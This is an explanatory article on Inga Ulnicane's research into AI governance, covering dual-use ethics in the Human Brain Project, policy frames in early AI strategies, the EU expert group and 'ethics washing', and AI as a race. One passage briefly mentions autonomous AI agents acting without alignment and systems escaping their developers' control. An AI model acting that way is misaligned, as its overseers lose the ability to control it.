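# Inga Ulnicane on how AI governance is framed and what it can learn from earlier technologies

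## Who is Inga Ulnicane, and how does she study AI policy?

Inga Ulnicane is a social scientist who studies the politics of science and technology policy, and in recent years has focused on artificial intelligence (AI). She is an assistant professor at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Cambridge. Her main subject is AI governance, meaning how state and non-state actors coordinate to regulate AI as a matter of public concern. She mainly studies policy documents, the strategies and reports in which governments, international organisations and think tanks set out what they want from AI, what they fear and who they think should act. The first of these documents appeared in 2016. Ulnicane asks how these organisations describe the problem, and whether they have learned anything from earlier technologies that also raised great hopes and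 fears.

Ulnicane worked at the University of Latvia, the Latvian Academy of Sciences, and the universities of Twente in the Netherlands and Vienna in Austria before joining De Montfort University in Leicester, where she wrote the first of her AI papers. She then held a research fellowship at the University of Birmingham. By October 2025 she was at Cambridge, announcing a talk in the Leverhulme Centre's research stream on the global politics of AI. A profile from the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), *Dr Inga Ulnicane*, places her between policy analysis, political science and the social study of science and technology, and mentions reports she wrote for the European Parliament and the European Commission. Her background explains much of her writing on AI, because she already had inside experience of governing a different technology.

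### The Human Brain Project and dual use

That technology was neuroscience. The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and involved about 500 scientists and engineers from more than 100 institutions in some 20 countries, with roughly €400 million from the European Union. They built a shared digital infrastructure for brain research, including brain simulations, robots and computers modelled on the brain. Between 4 and 5 per cent of the budget went to research on ethics and society, where Ulnicane began working on dual use in December 2017.

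Dual use is the possibility that civilian research also serves military, security or harmful purposes. In a short post for political scientists, Ulnicane gives the everyday example of the internet, which people hoped would spread openness and democracy but which later also became a tool of surveillance. In neuroscience, the worry is that knowledge gained to treat the brain could also help someone interrogate prisoners, "enhance" soldiers or build weapons that find their own targets.

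EU rules already partly covered the matter. Projects funded by Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time, had to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications". Ulnicane (2020), in *The governance of dual-use research in the EU*, found two faults in how the rule worked. The Commission had taken its definition of dual use from export controls, which deal with goods and software, so scientists doing basic research could conclude that it didn't concern them. The definition also distinguished only between civilian and military uses, which left out harmful uses by groups such as police forces or political parties. Civil and military work were not fully separated either, because the Commission's guidance let military partners take part and let projects develop generic technologies that armies might want, provided that the research itself was clearly civil.

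The project's ethics team, including Ulnicane, began work on a broader definition of dual use in 2015 and published it in December 2018 as an "Opinion on Responsible Dual Use". They replaced the distinction between civil and military uses with four domains (political, security, intelligence and military) and used the term "dual use of concern" for research in any of them that could threaten people's peace, health, safety, security or well-being. The term also covers research undertaken "without responsible regard to such potential uses", so carelessness is a ground for concern even if no harm follows. The team recommended, among other things, setting conditions for partnerships with institutions that take military money and creating an EU advisory body to oversee all EU-funded research with potential uses in the four domains. Research Professional News pointed out that open science makes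 the uses of brain research harder to manage, since anyone can use the results.

The team also consulted the public while it prepared the Opinion. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Citizens consulted on how to deal with possible dual use*, 2,048 people took part online in late 2017 and another 241 attended full-day workshops. They broadly supported brain research, and their most common worries included surveillance, hacking, AI and political control. Because the participants volunteered, they were probably more interested in the subject than most people, so the results are better evidence of what engaged citizens fear than of how common those fears are among Europeans.

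This work followed an approach called Responsible Innovation, which steers research towards social needs. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten described it in 2013 as "collective stewardship of science and innovation in the present" for the sake of the future, and gave it four dimensions. Anticipation means working out what research might lead to, intended or not. Reflexivity means that researchers examine their own purposes and assumptions. Inclusion means involving people from outside the laboratory, and responsiveness means changing course based on what they and the researchers find. The Human Brain Project used a close variant from a British research council, which uses the verbs anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Both versions place responsibility on institutions, including funders and their reward systems, rather than on the individual scientist's conscience.

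*Experimentation, learning, and dialogue* (Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles, 2023) describes how this worked in two workshops in 2017 and 2018. The ethics team chose laboratories whose research seemed likely to raise concerns, and kept each meeting to about 20 people. It worked mainly with doctoral students and early-career researchers, because they do most of the laboratory work. The scientists suggested using science fiction-style scenarios, which resembled their own research closely enough to provoke them but were strange enough that nobody had to defend a real project. Afterwards, the teams involved changed how they reported on the possible implications of their work.

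Workshops of this kind take a lot of preparation and could not have reached all of the project's 100-odd laboratories. In December 2018 the project's directorate therefore set up a Dual Use Working Group, with members from every division, to carry out the Opinion's recommendations. Ulnicane co-chaired and later chaired it. About 15 people met online for an hour every two months. Most were "ethics rapporteurs", researchers or managers who each year wrote one page on the ethical issues in their part of the project and discussed it with the ethics team and an independent advisory board. The group added dual use to the issues covered on that page.

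The answers were often disappointing. Some rapporteurs surveyed their colleagues, who thought the question was about armies and replied that their research had no dual use. Others said that misuse was a very remote possibility, or that anything can be misused. The group kept talking and refused requests for a checklist, partly because one drawn up early would list the wrong dangers. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, had pointed out in 1980 that people know too little about a technology's effects when it is young, and find it too entrenched to change once they know more.

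There is little evidence that any of this changed the science. Ulnicane and colleagues concede that success in changing research culture is difficult to measure. The workshops were confidential, and the accounts of the group's work come from the people who did it. Aicardi, Datta Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Looking Back on the Human Brain Project's Foresight Lab 2013-2020*, found considerable concern about misuse among the scientists they worked with, but thought that foresight still lacked the means to influence research priorities. A safer claim is that a very large technical project can get its researchers to discuss misuse regularly without taking much of their time.

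The working group is cited in the *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), a guide for policymakers from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The toolkit supports nine principles that the OECD adopted in 2019, the last of which concerns anticipating and monitoring misuse. Its section on safety and security presents the group as an example to consider and adopts its four domains. The entry is only a few lines long and makes a small error in crediting the group with issuing the Opinion, when the directorate created the group to follow the Opinion up. The toolkit does not attribute its general advice, such as scenario planning, to the project. Although the toolkit uses the group as an example, Ulnicane and colleagues argue against standardised toolkits. The project itself left behind an online training tool on dual use,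 which includes a quiz.

### Reading policy for its frames

In her papers on AI, Ulnicane studies texts rather than laboratories. Her main tool is the policy frame, a term from the policy scholars Martin Rein and Donald Schön for a story about what is wrong and how to fix it. Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues give AI ethics as an example in *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, published in print in 2021. People who use the ethics frame think agreed principles can reduce AI's risks, so they recommend guidelines on matters such as privacy and fairness. Someone who blames the market power of a few companies will think guidelines don't address the problem, and may suspect the companies of welcoming them to delay regulation. The two could agree on every fact about the technology and still want different policies. Ulnicane studies what Rein and Schön call rhetorical frames, which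 appear in texts, rather than action frames, which appear in what policymakers do.

Ulnicane follows the policy scholar Carol Bacchi's advice to look for what a text leaves unsaid. Bacchi argues that any description of a problem limits the remedies people will think of. For example, a government could write a plan for health or climate change and include AI where it helps. If it writes a plan for AI instead, it has already decided that AI deserves the attention and the money, and nobody has to argue for that decision. Every text omits nearly everything, though, so an omission counts as evidence only when there is some reason to expect the missing subject, such as when the authors promise two things that may conflict and never discuss the conflict.

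Ulnicane also treats AI as an emerging technology, which allows comparison with neuroscience or nanotechnology. She takes the definition from Daniele Rotolo, Diana Hicks and Ben Martin, who characterize an emerging technology by its radical novelty, fast growth, coherence, prominent impact, and uncertainty and ambiguity. The term "artificial intelligence" dates from the 1950s, which seems to conflict with radical novelty, but Ulnicane responds that the major advances and uses came much later, with more computing power and data. Her papers list the other traits but omit coherence, the one AI fits worst. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, describes AI as a "catch-all term" for many subfields in one of the documents she studies. Lessons from earlier technologies may therefore suit some kinds of AI better than others.

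In studying the hype around emerging technologies, Ulnicane follows Harro van Lente and colleagues, who examine what hype does rather than whether it is accurate. Shared expectations put a subject on the agenda, make it respectable and bring in money, and in time people write them into guidelines and technical requirements. After 2016, for example, governments and other organisations published many AI strategies almost simultaneously and discussed them at the same international forums, and several acknowledged reviewing other countries' policies while preparing their own. None of this depended on whether the forecasts behind the strategies were accurate. This approach helps explain why a policy came about, but it is much less useful for judging the policy, because telling whether a government is preparing for a real upheaval or an imaginary one requires checking the forecast.

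The last tool is the idea of the technological fix, a technical solution offered as a quick and cheap answer to a complex social problem. Ulnicane (2022), in *Emerging technology for economic competitiveness or societal challenges?*, illustrates it with a contrast from Collingridge. Engineers with enough money and organisation can put men on the moon, but they are far from certain to succeed in getting food to the poor, because that depends on how people and institutions behave as well as on the equipment. Policy scholars call the second kind of problem "wicked", meaning that people disagree about what the problem is and no solution settles it for good. Technology may still help with a wicked problem, but it is a mistake to treat it as the whole answer. Ulnicane later coined the term "governance fix" for a similar mistake about governance.

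### The 49 documents

Several of her papers apply these tools to the same 49 AI policy documents, published between 2016 and the end of 2018. Their authors include national governments, international organisations, think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups. All are in English, originally or in official translation, and come from the European Union (which then included Britain), the United States, or international and regional bodies based there.

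No central register of policy documents exists, as it does for scientific articles, so Ulnicane and colleagues had to decide what counted as one. They set four conditions:

- AI had to feature in the title or summary.
- The document had to deal with AI policy as a whole, and not with AI in a single field such as health or education.
- It had to stand on its own, which excluded responses to consultations.
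- It had to address national, regional or global policy, which excluded guidelines concerned purely with ethical principles.

They found documents by following policy debates, tracing references from one document to the next and searching four websites that tracked AI policy. Six members of the team then coded the texts in NVivo, a program for labelling and sorting passages, and looked for patterns among the passages on each theme. They met regularly to compare results and settle questions. Such meetings are a normal safeguard in qualitative research, but they don't measure how often two coders working separately would have labelled a passage the same way.

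Without a register, the team could not draw a random sample or know how many documents it missed. The 49 documents also come from fewer than 49 independent sources. Five are from one British parliamentary group on AI, and four of those only report on single meetings, whereas a House of Lords report in the same collection followed a long consultation. The collection can show that an idea was in circulation, but it is a poor basis for estimating what share of policymakers held it.

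The second condition excluded documents about AI in health. Ulnicane and colleagues note that governments might have addressed AI in their health or climate policies. Some governments may therefore have done what the team found missing, but in documents it did not collect.

The collection also leaves out most of the world. Ulnicane names Asia, Latin America, the Middle East and Africa as regions for later research. The omission of China matters especially, because European and American authors so often wrote about AI as a contest with it. The team chose the closing date to leave time for the analysis, so the collection predates ChatGPT and the EU's AI Act and covers only the first wave of AI policy.

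Finally, these documents show only what organisations wrote. A government that promised to involve the public would look the same in this collection whether or not it kept the promise. Ulnicane acknowledges this limitation and leaves it to future studies to examine how the rhetoric turned into laws, budgets and programmes.

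## What do policy documents expect of AI governance, and what can earlier technologies teach it?

The authors of the 49 documents often called for "governance" of AI, but they hardly ever defined the word. Some used it for whatever governments do, and others as a near-synonym for ethics or regulation. In their paper on how the documents frame governance, Ulnicane and colleagues therefore borrow a scheme from Susana Borrás and Jakob Edler, two scholars of innovation policy. It sorts governance by who drives change, the state or others, and by whether a few dominant actors direct it from above. Borrás and Edler (2020), in *The Roles of the State in the Governance of Socio-Technical Systems' Transformation*, give an example of each of the four resulting modes:

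| | State actors drive change | Non-state actors drive change |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchical** | Command and control (nuclear power) | Oligopoly (automated vehicles) |
| **Non-hierarchical** | State as first among equals (smart cities) | Self-regulation (cryptocurrencies) |

Ulnicane and colleagues find that the documents describe the AI industry as an oligopoly. The European Economic and Social Committee wrote in 2017 that "the vast majority of the development of AI" was in the hands of the "big five" technology companies. Researchers at New York University's AI Now Institute had warned a year earlier that the people who design AI systems might also decide what counts as ethical behaviour. The proposed remedy was a more active state and more public engagement. However, Ulnicane and colleagues quote only a few documents on the power of large companies, and the consultancies in the collection,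 which sell AI services, may have seen it differently.

### What the state and the public should do

Borrás and Edler distinguish 13 roles that a state can play when a technology changes society. Ulnicane and colleagues find several of them in the documents, including these five:

- **Promoter.** The state champions the technology. Cédric Villani, the mathematician and politician who wrote the French report, wanted it to be "a key driver" of change and to set an example in its own work.
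- **Guarantor.** The state protects people from the risks. The British parliamentary group on AI wrote that government must "set the boundaries for what AI can and cannot do".
- **Facilitator.** The state makes it easier for others to act. The Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, suggested public funding for research that companies, universities and government could do together before companies compete over products.
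- **Moderator.** The state negotiates between groups that want different things. The example here is Vinnova, Sweden's innovation agency, which stressed cooperation with stakeholders.
- **Enabler of societal engagement.** The state brings people into decisions. The European Commission promised to set up the European AI Alliance, a forum open to many kinds of participant.

The moderator example is the weakest, because a government can cooperate with every group without settling any dispute between them. Ulnicane and colleagues read the mixture as an attempt to appeal to both sides of the controversy by promising promotion to people who are hopeful about AI and protection to those who are worried. A government that has put money and prestige into a national AI industry has a reason to be lenient with it, though the documents present promotion and protection as balanced. Borrás and Edler also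 warn against "unrealistic aspirations" for the state, and they call their list, drawn from four cases, a "pre-study".

The policy documents agreed that the public should have a say, but differed on who the public was. The American branch of the IEEE, an engineers' professional body, valued academics, companies and government for their expertise. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reported that AI experts themselves thought AI couldn't be left to experts. The Economic and Social Committee wanted to include consumers, trade unions, schools, hospitals and philosophers, among others. Some organisations also proposed roles for themselves. The Committee announced that it would shape the public debate, and the IEEE's European policy group named the IEEE among the bodies that EU institutions should work with on technical standards.

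Ulnicane and colleagues find that the documents give little consideration to three well-known difficulties: people with different values may still disagree after a long discussion, good consultation takes a lot of money and staff time, and well-resourced private interests may take over the forum (known as capture). Neglecting capture is the most serious omission, because public engagement was meant to offset the power of large companies, which can afford to send someone to every meeting.

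Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, examined whether policymakers follow the public's concerns by comparing about 4.9 million public Twitter messages on AI with 1,477 from members of the US Congress between 2017 and 2019. When the public paid more attention to AI, Congress tended to do so afterwards. The pattern held for messages about AI in general and about its economic side, but not for those about ethics. Twitter users aren't a cross-section of the public, and posting a message isn't the same as taking part in a consultation. Still, the result gives little reason to hope that lawmakers will pay attention to ethical concerns just because people voice them.

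### The expert group and "ethics washing"

Ulnicane and colleagues use the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in June 2018, to illustrate these difficulties. Its 52 members had to write ethics guidelines and then policy and investment recommendations. The Commission had chosen them through an open call, but Ulnicane and colleagues conclude that industry largely dominated the group and that academia and civil society had limited representation. They cite one of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who called the result "ethics washing", a term for companies talking about ethics to delay or avoid binding law.

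The membership figures support only part of this. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with lobby associations, which is half the group, and only four experts in ethics. Breton (2022), answering a parliamentary question for the Commission, said that after some members had been replaced, the final 50 were 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Industry was the largest bloc but not a majority, and academia was fairly well represented, but civil society was not. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reports that Europe's trade union confederation got a seat only after one of its member unions gave one up. EUobserver also found that at least nine of the academic and civil society members belonged to institutions with funding ties to large technology companies, though two of the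 academics it named denied that the money had affected their work on the group.

The drafting history is better evidence of industry's influence. Metzinger and a colleague from the online retailer Zalando had to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then threatened to leave if the word "non-negotiable" stayed in, and the group's chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to take it out. The final guidelines listed "critical concerns" instead. In a March presentation, Metzinger (2019) described the guidelines as "strongly industry-dominated".

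Academics as well as industry pushed for deletions. Klöver and Fanta report that a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, was reduced to a footnote after two academics threatened to withdraw.

*The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019) gives the fullest reply to the charge. Nathalie Smuha had coordinated the group at the Commission, but she wrote in her own name. She points out that the Commission had asked for voluntary guidelines, so critics who wanted binding rules were blaming the wrong people. When comments on the first draft raised ethics washing, the group set up a small legal task force, which separated legal duties from ethical ones and stressed that the guidelines were no substitute for regulation. Smuha also argues that no bloc could impose its views, since the group adopted the text by consensus.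 Any member could have written a dissenting opinion, and none did. On the most disputed points, including long-term risks, members often didn't divide by whether they came from industry, academia or civil society.

Consensus is a weaker defence than Smuha suggests. It stops companies from forcing something into a text, but it also lets any large bloc remove what it dislikes by threatening to walk out. Metzinger says the red lines were lost this way. The group's rules allowed members to vote on the matter if consensus failed, but doing so risked losing the companies that were supposed to follow the guidelines. Ulnicane and colleagues list the need for agreement and the risk of capture separately, but here each made the other worse.

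The Commission defended the group's makeup by saying that its work went well beyond ethics and needed companies of different sizes and from different sectors. DIGITALEUROPE, the industry association whose director sat on the group, also praised its diversity in *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019). The Commission's argument explains why there were so many companies, but not why there were so few consumer groups and unions. According to internal documents cited by EUobserver, the EU had originally planned for more civil society experts and fewer corporate ones.

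Ethics did not replace law in Europe, even if companies hoped it would. In June 2019 the same group recommended exploring binding rules, including mandatory auditing for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act used five of the guidelines' seven requirements. The charge that ethics delayed law is harder to judge. The group interrupted its discussion of legislation in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but it still delivered its recommendations on schedule. One of the members responsible for drafting them, Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, later called the part on regulation "rather watered-down".

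Metzinger's own verdict was also mixed. In the article that made the charge of ethics washing famous, partly reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the guidelines a compromise he wasn't proud of, but also "the best in the world on the subject". The charge fairly describes what some companies seem to have wanted from the process, but it doesn't fit the whole document.

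More recent complaints concern the technical standards and codes that put the AI Act into practice. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) found that Microsoft representatives regularly headed the German, British and Irish delegations to the committee writing Europe's AI standards. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* estimates that five large American technology companies spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025. Both organisations campaign against corporate influence, and their figures show access and resources rather than which rules changed as a result. Capture does not always involve the largest companies. *Solving AI ethics?* (2025), a *Journal of European Public Policy* study of the insurance industry, describes how one professional group used EU work on AI ethics to strengthen its position.

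### Six lessons from earlier technologies

If these difficulties are well known, people who work on AI policy could have learned about them from other fields. In *Good governance as a response to discontents?*, Ulnicane, Eke and colleagues (2021) complain that the debate on AI sounded like the technology policy of several decades ago, when governments cared mainly about growth and prestige and dealt mostly with companies and universities. They draw six lessons from later scholarship on emerging technologies.

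The lesson on inclusive governance is that government, companies and civil society should take part in a balanced and transparent way. Ulnicane and colleagues refer to the economist Mancur Olson, who explained that this rarely happens by itself because business interests are easier to organise and have more money than a scattered public. To balance its expert group, the Commission could, for example, have reserved more seats for civil society and paid small organisations for their time, though Ulnicane and colleagues don't go into such detail.

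They also want governments to do more than correct market failures by, for instance, funding research that companies neglect. A government following this advice would try to reduce the harm a new technology does and involve the people affected while its direction can still be changed. They advise policymakers to put solving social problems before growth, for example by including AI in a climate plan rather than giving it a plan of its own.

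The fourth lesson is to collaborate across borders rather than treat AI as a race that one country wins. Scientists already collaborate internationally to combine expertise and share expensive equipment, although distance and cultural differences make it harder. Governments can support them through science diplomacy, which joins science policy with foreign affairs. That would mean funding joint projects as well as national ones, and negotiating common rules. Some policymakers had suggested a CERN for AI, modelled on the European laboratory near Geneva where physicists from many countries share particle accelerators. Ulnicane and colleagues ask whether AI needs a single large site or whether a network would suit it better.

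They leave the question open, but it combines two separate issues, location and cost. Physicists have to use a machine in a particular place, whereas AI researchers can use a distant data centre, which favours a network like the Human Brain Project. But public researchers who wanted to train models as large as those of the leading companies would probably have to pool their budgets for computing power, even if they stayed at their own institutions.

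The lesson on ethics is the most original of the six. Most AI ethics guidelines follow medical ethics, which grew out of the trials of Nazi doctors and relies on four principles: doing good, avoiding harm, justice and respect for autonomy. Ulnicane and colleagues object that medical ethics assumes the research is worthwhile. Finding a cure plainly is, so the main task is protecting patients. But it isn't obvious that a given AI system should exist at all. They recommend building on computing ethics, which goes back to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in the 1950s and has long dealt with privacy, power and the effects of computers on work. An ethics board that followed this advice would ask who gains from a system and whether anyone needs it before asking how to make it fair.

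The expert group's guidelines show the strong influence of medical ethics. Three of their four principles, respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness, closely match medical ones, and the fourth is explicability. Smuha mentions that members argued over whether to include the remaining medical principle, doing good, which is not among the four they adopted.

The last lesson is to use Responsible Innovation, the approach behind the ethics work in the Human Brain Project. If researchers or the public foresaw a problem, the response could range from new funding rules to a moratorium. Ulnicane and colleagues acknowledge that people have mostly used the approach in individual projects and laboratories, and want to connect it to national policy. That connection matters a great deal for AI because, while the Human Brain Project's public funder could insist on such work, a company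 that pays for its own research can ignore the approach unless the law requires it.

All six lessons come from the writings of technology governance scholars, and none from comparing how particular technologies turned out. For example, Ulnicane and colleagues mention that Responsible Innovation has been tried in nanotechnology, geoengineering and synthetic biology, but they don't examine whether those fields did better because of it. The lessons are therefore sensible proposals backed by little evidence of results. Ulnicane and colleagues also decline to give concrete recommendations, arguing that these should suit each place and its traditions. This is reasonable, but it gives officials little to act on and makes the lessons hard to prove wrong.

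### Is AI like earlier technologies?

The lessons of earlier technologies are useful only if AI resembles those technologies, and the 49 documents differ on whether it does. The US government expected AI to bring risks "as with most transformative technologies". A study for the European Parliament argued that the break with the past would be too great for the internet or mobile phones to serve even as a starting point. The British parliamentary group thought that AI was causing inequality, bias and abuse of power to resurface, but that automated decision-making and potentially catastrophic security threats raised new problems. Comparisons could also be selective. The consultancy Accenture cited the internet as proof that a basic technology "can serve everyone", without mentioning surveillance or people who have no access.

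The case that AI differs from earlier technologies has become stronger since 2021. Unlike reactors, AI agents choose their next steps, and their developers can't always explain why. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) lists "autonomous agents acting without alignment", meaning agents whose behaviour doesn't match what people want, among the potentially irreversible dangers. Speed is the other main difference. Building a nuclear bomb takes rare materials and large plants, but anyone can cheaply copy an AI model once its developer has released it, so governance would have to work at "software speed". The Commission's expert group needed nine months to write voluntary guidelines and had no time to test its checklist in practice as planned.

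This is a serious problem for the six lessons. Dialogue with researchers can influence what they decide to build, but it can't stop a system that behaves in ways they didn't foresee. Ulnicane and colleagues say little about how to test such a system or keep it under control. They accept that every technology has some unique features. Their best reply is that someone still decides to build and release the system, for some purpose and at someone's expense, and that a faster technology makes those decisions more urgent. This reply works for questions of power and purpose, but AI also needs technical safeguards.

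Researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology have thought more about how a comparison can help when two technologies differ. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 such works and accepts most of the usual objections, including that AI has uses throughout the economy, that it is hard to detect, that it comes largely from private developers, and that experts disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because people can also learn from a nuclear policy that failed, or from why a successful one wouldn't work for AI.

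In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, one of the teams Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals won't accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. They add that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a common interest in restraint. This is more specific than the advice to replace competition with collaboration, because it identifies when collaboration is likely.

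Borrás and Edler use nuclear power as their example of command and control by the state, whereas the policy documents describe AI as an oligopoly of companies. This limits what nuclear history can teach AI governance, because treaties between governments can work for AI only if those governments can control the companies. Perhaps for this reason, some AI governance follows other models. Hatz notes that the EU's AI Act and the OECD's AI principles draw on product safety law and responsible innovation, an approach closer to what Ulnicane and colleagues recommend.

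Wider comparisons also leave the matter unsettled. Allen and Chan (2017), one of the works in Hatz's review, examined how the US government had managed nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology. They emphasised goals for AI that included limiting catastrophic risks, supporting peaceful uses and preserving American leadership. Ulnicane and colleagues also looked back at earlier technologies, but warned against treating AI as a contest for leadership.

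## Is AI policy about economic competition or about society's problems?

One of the six lessons was that governments should put social problems before growth. In her 2022 paper on the purpose of AI policy, Ulnicane used two frames from research on technology policy to examine the goals for AI in the 49 documents.

The older frame is economic growth. Technology policy became a separate field in the 1950s and 1960s, and governments judged it by growth, productivity and national competitiveness. They intervened where markets invested too little, and they assumed that new technology did good. In the newer frame, Grand societal challenges, governments use technology policy to help solve large public problems such as climate change and health. Policymakers start from a need, involve people from outside science and business, and accept that an invention can make things worse. This frame spread in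 the early 21st century but did not replace the growth frame, so a single policy may now contain both.

Some scholars call the interest in Grand challenges a "normative turn", which implies that earlier technology policy had no values. Ulnicane objects that putting growth first is also a value judgement, as when a minister defends a programme by its effect on GDP.

### Two purposes side by side

Ulnicane finds both frames in the documents. The US president's office repeated a forecast that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 in the countries studied, and the British parliamentary group cited an estimate of £140 billion for the UK economy by 2034. The measures proposed for growth were old ones, such as more research money and more skilled workers. The International Telecommunication Union expected AI to be central to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which include ending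 poverty and combating climate change. Only a few authors, including Villani, also wanted studies of AI's weaknesses in addressing such problems.

Her main complaint about the second group of promises is that they present AI as a technological fix for "wicked" problems. The term "grand challenge" also changed its meaning. Britain's industrial strategy named AI as one of four grand challenges, alongside clean growth, an ageing society and the future of mobility. That makes the technology a goal in itself, although the frame was meant to treat it as a means.

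Ulnicane had planned to study a controversy between the two frames, but found none. The policy documents mention both aims together and rarely discuss whether they are compatible. Villani came close to addressing this with a call for "more energy-efficient collective growth", but said little about what it would involve. The omission is notable because the aims can conflict, as when a new data centre adds to both growth and emissions. They can also coincide, as when software that detects tumours saves lives and makes money. A useful policy would state which aim comes first when they conflict. Ulnicane doesn't work through such cases either, and leaves the trade-offs to later research.

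The paper is also limited because Ulnicane chose the two frames in advance and left out the documents' statements about security. She therefore could not have found that some governments wanted AI mainly for military strength. Much of the later argument about an AI race depends on that third purpose.

### "European industry cannot miss the train"

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), the EU's first AI strategy, uses both frames on its opening page. It begins with chronic disease, road deaths and climate change, and gives examples of AI already in use, such as Danish emergency services diagnosing cardiac arrest from the sound of a caller's voice. It then warns of "fierce global competition".

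The warning rested on a comparison of private investment in AI in 2016, which was about €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe, €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The Commission wanted public and private investment in the EU, then €4–5 billion a year, to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020 and to exceed that sum every year for the following decade. The comparison came from a report that the consultancy McKinsey had prepared for a summit of EU leaders in Tallinn in September 2017. Ulnicane (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in the European Union*, points out that the Commission cited the same report in its plan of December 2018 and again in its white paper of February 2020. For more than two years, one consultancy's figures for a single year thus supported the case that Europe was behind. The figures also measured investment, which is a poor guide to the benefits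 of AI.

The strategy says that "European industry cannot miss the train". In a short post about her paper, Ulnicane replies that it can take another train, and asks where it wants to go. Her question is fair, but the line is about ordinary companies adopting AI, and the European Commission had some reason to worry about them. In 2017 only 25 per cent of large EU companies and 10 per cent of small and medium-sized ones used big data analytics. If AI makes companies more productive, those that adopt it late lose several years of the benefit, so this part of the strategy would make sense even if Europe were not in a race with China or the United States.

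### Values as a selling point

The European Commission also thought that European values were good for business. It wrote that the EU's approach to technology, including its new data protection law, "creates a competitive edge". The December 2018 plan, which it prepared with the member states, gave the same reason for leading on ethics. Ulnicane asks whether this turns ethics into a tool of business interests.

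Ulnicane approaches the question through two theories of why the EU has influence in the world. The first is that it spreads norms such as democracy and human rights. The second is that foreign companies must follow European rules if they want to sell in its single market. She finds the two closely connected in AI policy. The Commission wanted rules to protect rights, and also expected those rules to make people trust AI enough to buy it.

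Ethics guidelines came before law, although the European Parliament had requested a law on robots in February 2017. People mostly remember that request for suggesting that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, an idea that more than 200 experts and industry leaders attacked in an open letter. The High-Level Expert Group published its ethics guidelines in April 2019, and the Commission set out options for regulation in its 2020 white paper. The white paper proposed strict requirements only for "high-risk" AI, meaning AI used in a sensitive sector, such as health care or transport, in a way that could cause serious harm. It left out military AI without explaining why, although the EU was setting up a defence fund that would support it. Ulnicane calls the omission questionable, since the public was being consulted on everything else.

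The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Briganti Dini, in *The EU’s Response to the Fragmented Emergence of Artificial Intelligence*, describes thousands of amendments and significant corporate lobbying before the European Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and those for AI inside products such as toys and lifts a year later. Six days before the first deadline, the Digital Omnibus amendment came into force and postponed the two start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

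The delay is hard to reconcile with the idea that strict rules are a competitive advantage. If the duties helped European companies, those companies wouldn't benefit from postponing them. The delay also had a practical reason, since the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. The amendment didn't only loosen the law, because it also banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, had already argued that rules would not be enough, and that Europe can credibly uphold its regulatory model only if it also invests in infrastructure and supports its own AI companies. On that argument, the EU needs economic growth partly in order to uphold its values.

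### Objections to a new space race

In March 2022 Ulnicane published a three-page argument against "the new space race" in the journal *AI & Society*. She objects to portraying AI as a contest between great powers, which one country will win while the others fall behind. She argues that this story treats technology as a zero-sum game, puts pressure on governments to regulate less, and places high technology above social issues.

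*Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2022) collects examples from 2017 and 2018 of political leaders treating AI as a race between countries. China's government wanted the country to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Russia's president said that whoever led in AI would "rule the world". In the first four months of 2018, Britain, France and the EU all declared their ambition to lead. But some of the same leaders also proposed cooperation. When the French president announced that France would be a leader in AI, he also suggested an international panel on AI like the one on climate change. Ulnicane and colleagues compare this with what the sociologist Robert Merton called "competitive cooperation" among scientists, who race to make a discovery but still exchange ideas. Merton's term describes what governments were doing more accurately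 than "race" does.

The zero-sum objection draws on the economist Paul Krugman, who argued in *Competitiveness* (1994) that countries don't compete as companies do. A company that can't pay its bills closes, but a country carries on. Pepsi's success tends to hurt Coca-Cola, because neither sells much to the other's workers. Europe and the United States are each other's customers and suppliers, so growth in one tends to help the other.

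Krugman also tested the claim that foreign competition had held back American living standards. If it had, the purchasing power of American output, including what it could buy abroad, would have grown much more slowly than output itself. Between 1959 and 1973, output per hour of work grew by 1.85 per cent a year and its purchasing power by 1.87 per cent. Between 1973 and 1990, the figures were 0.73 and 0.65 per cent. Slower productivity growth at home therefore explained 91 per cent of the slowdown in purchasing power growth.

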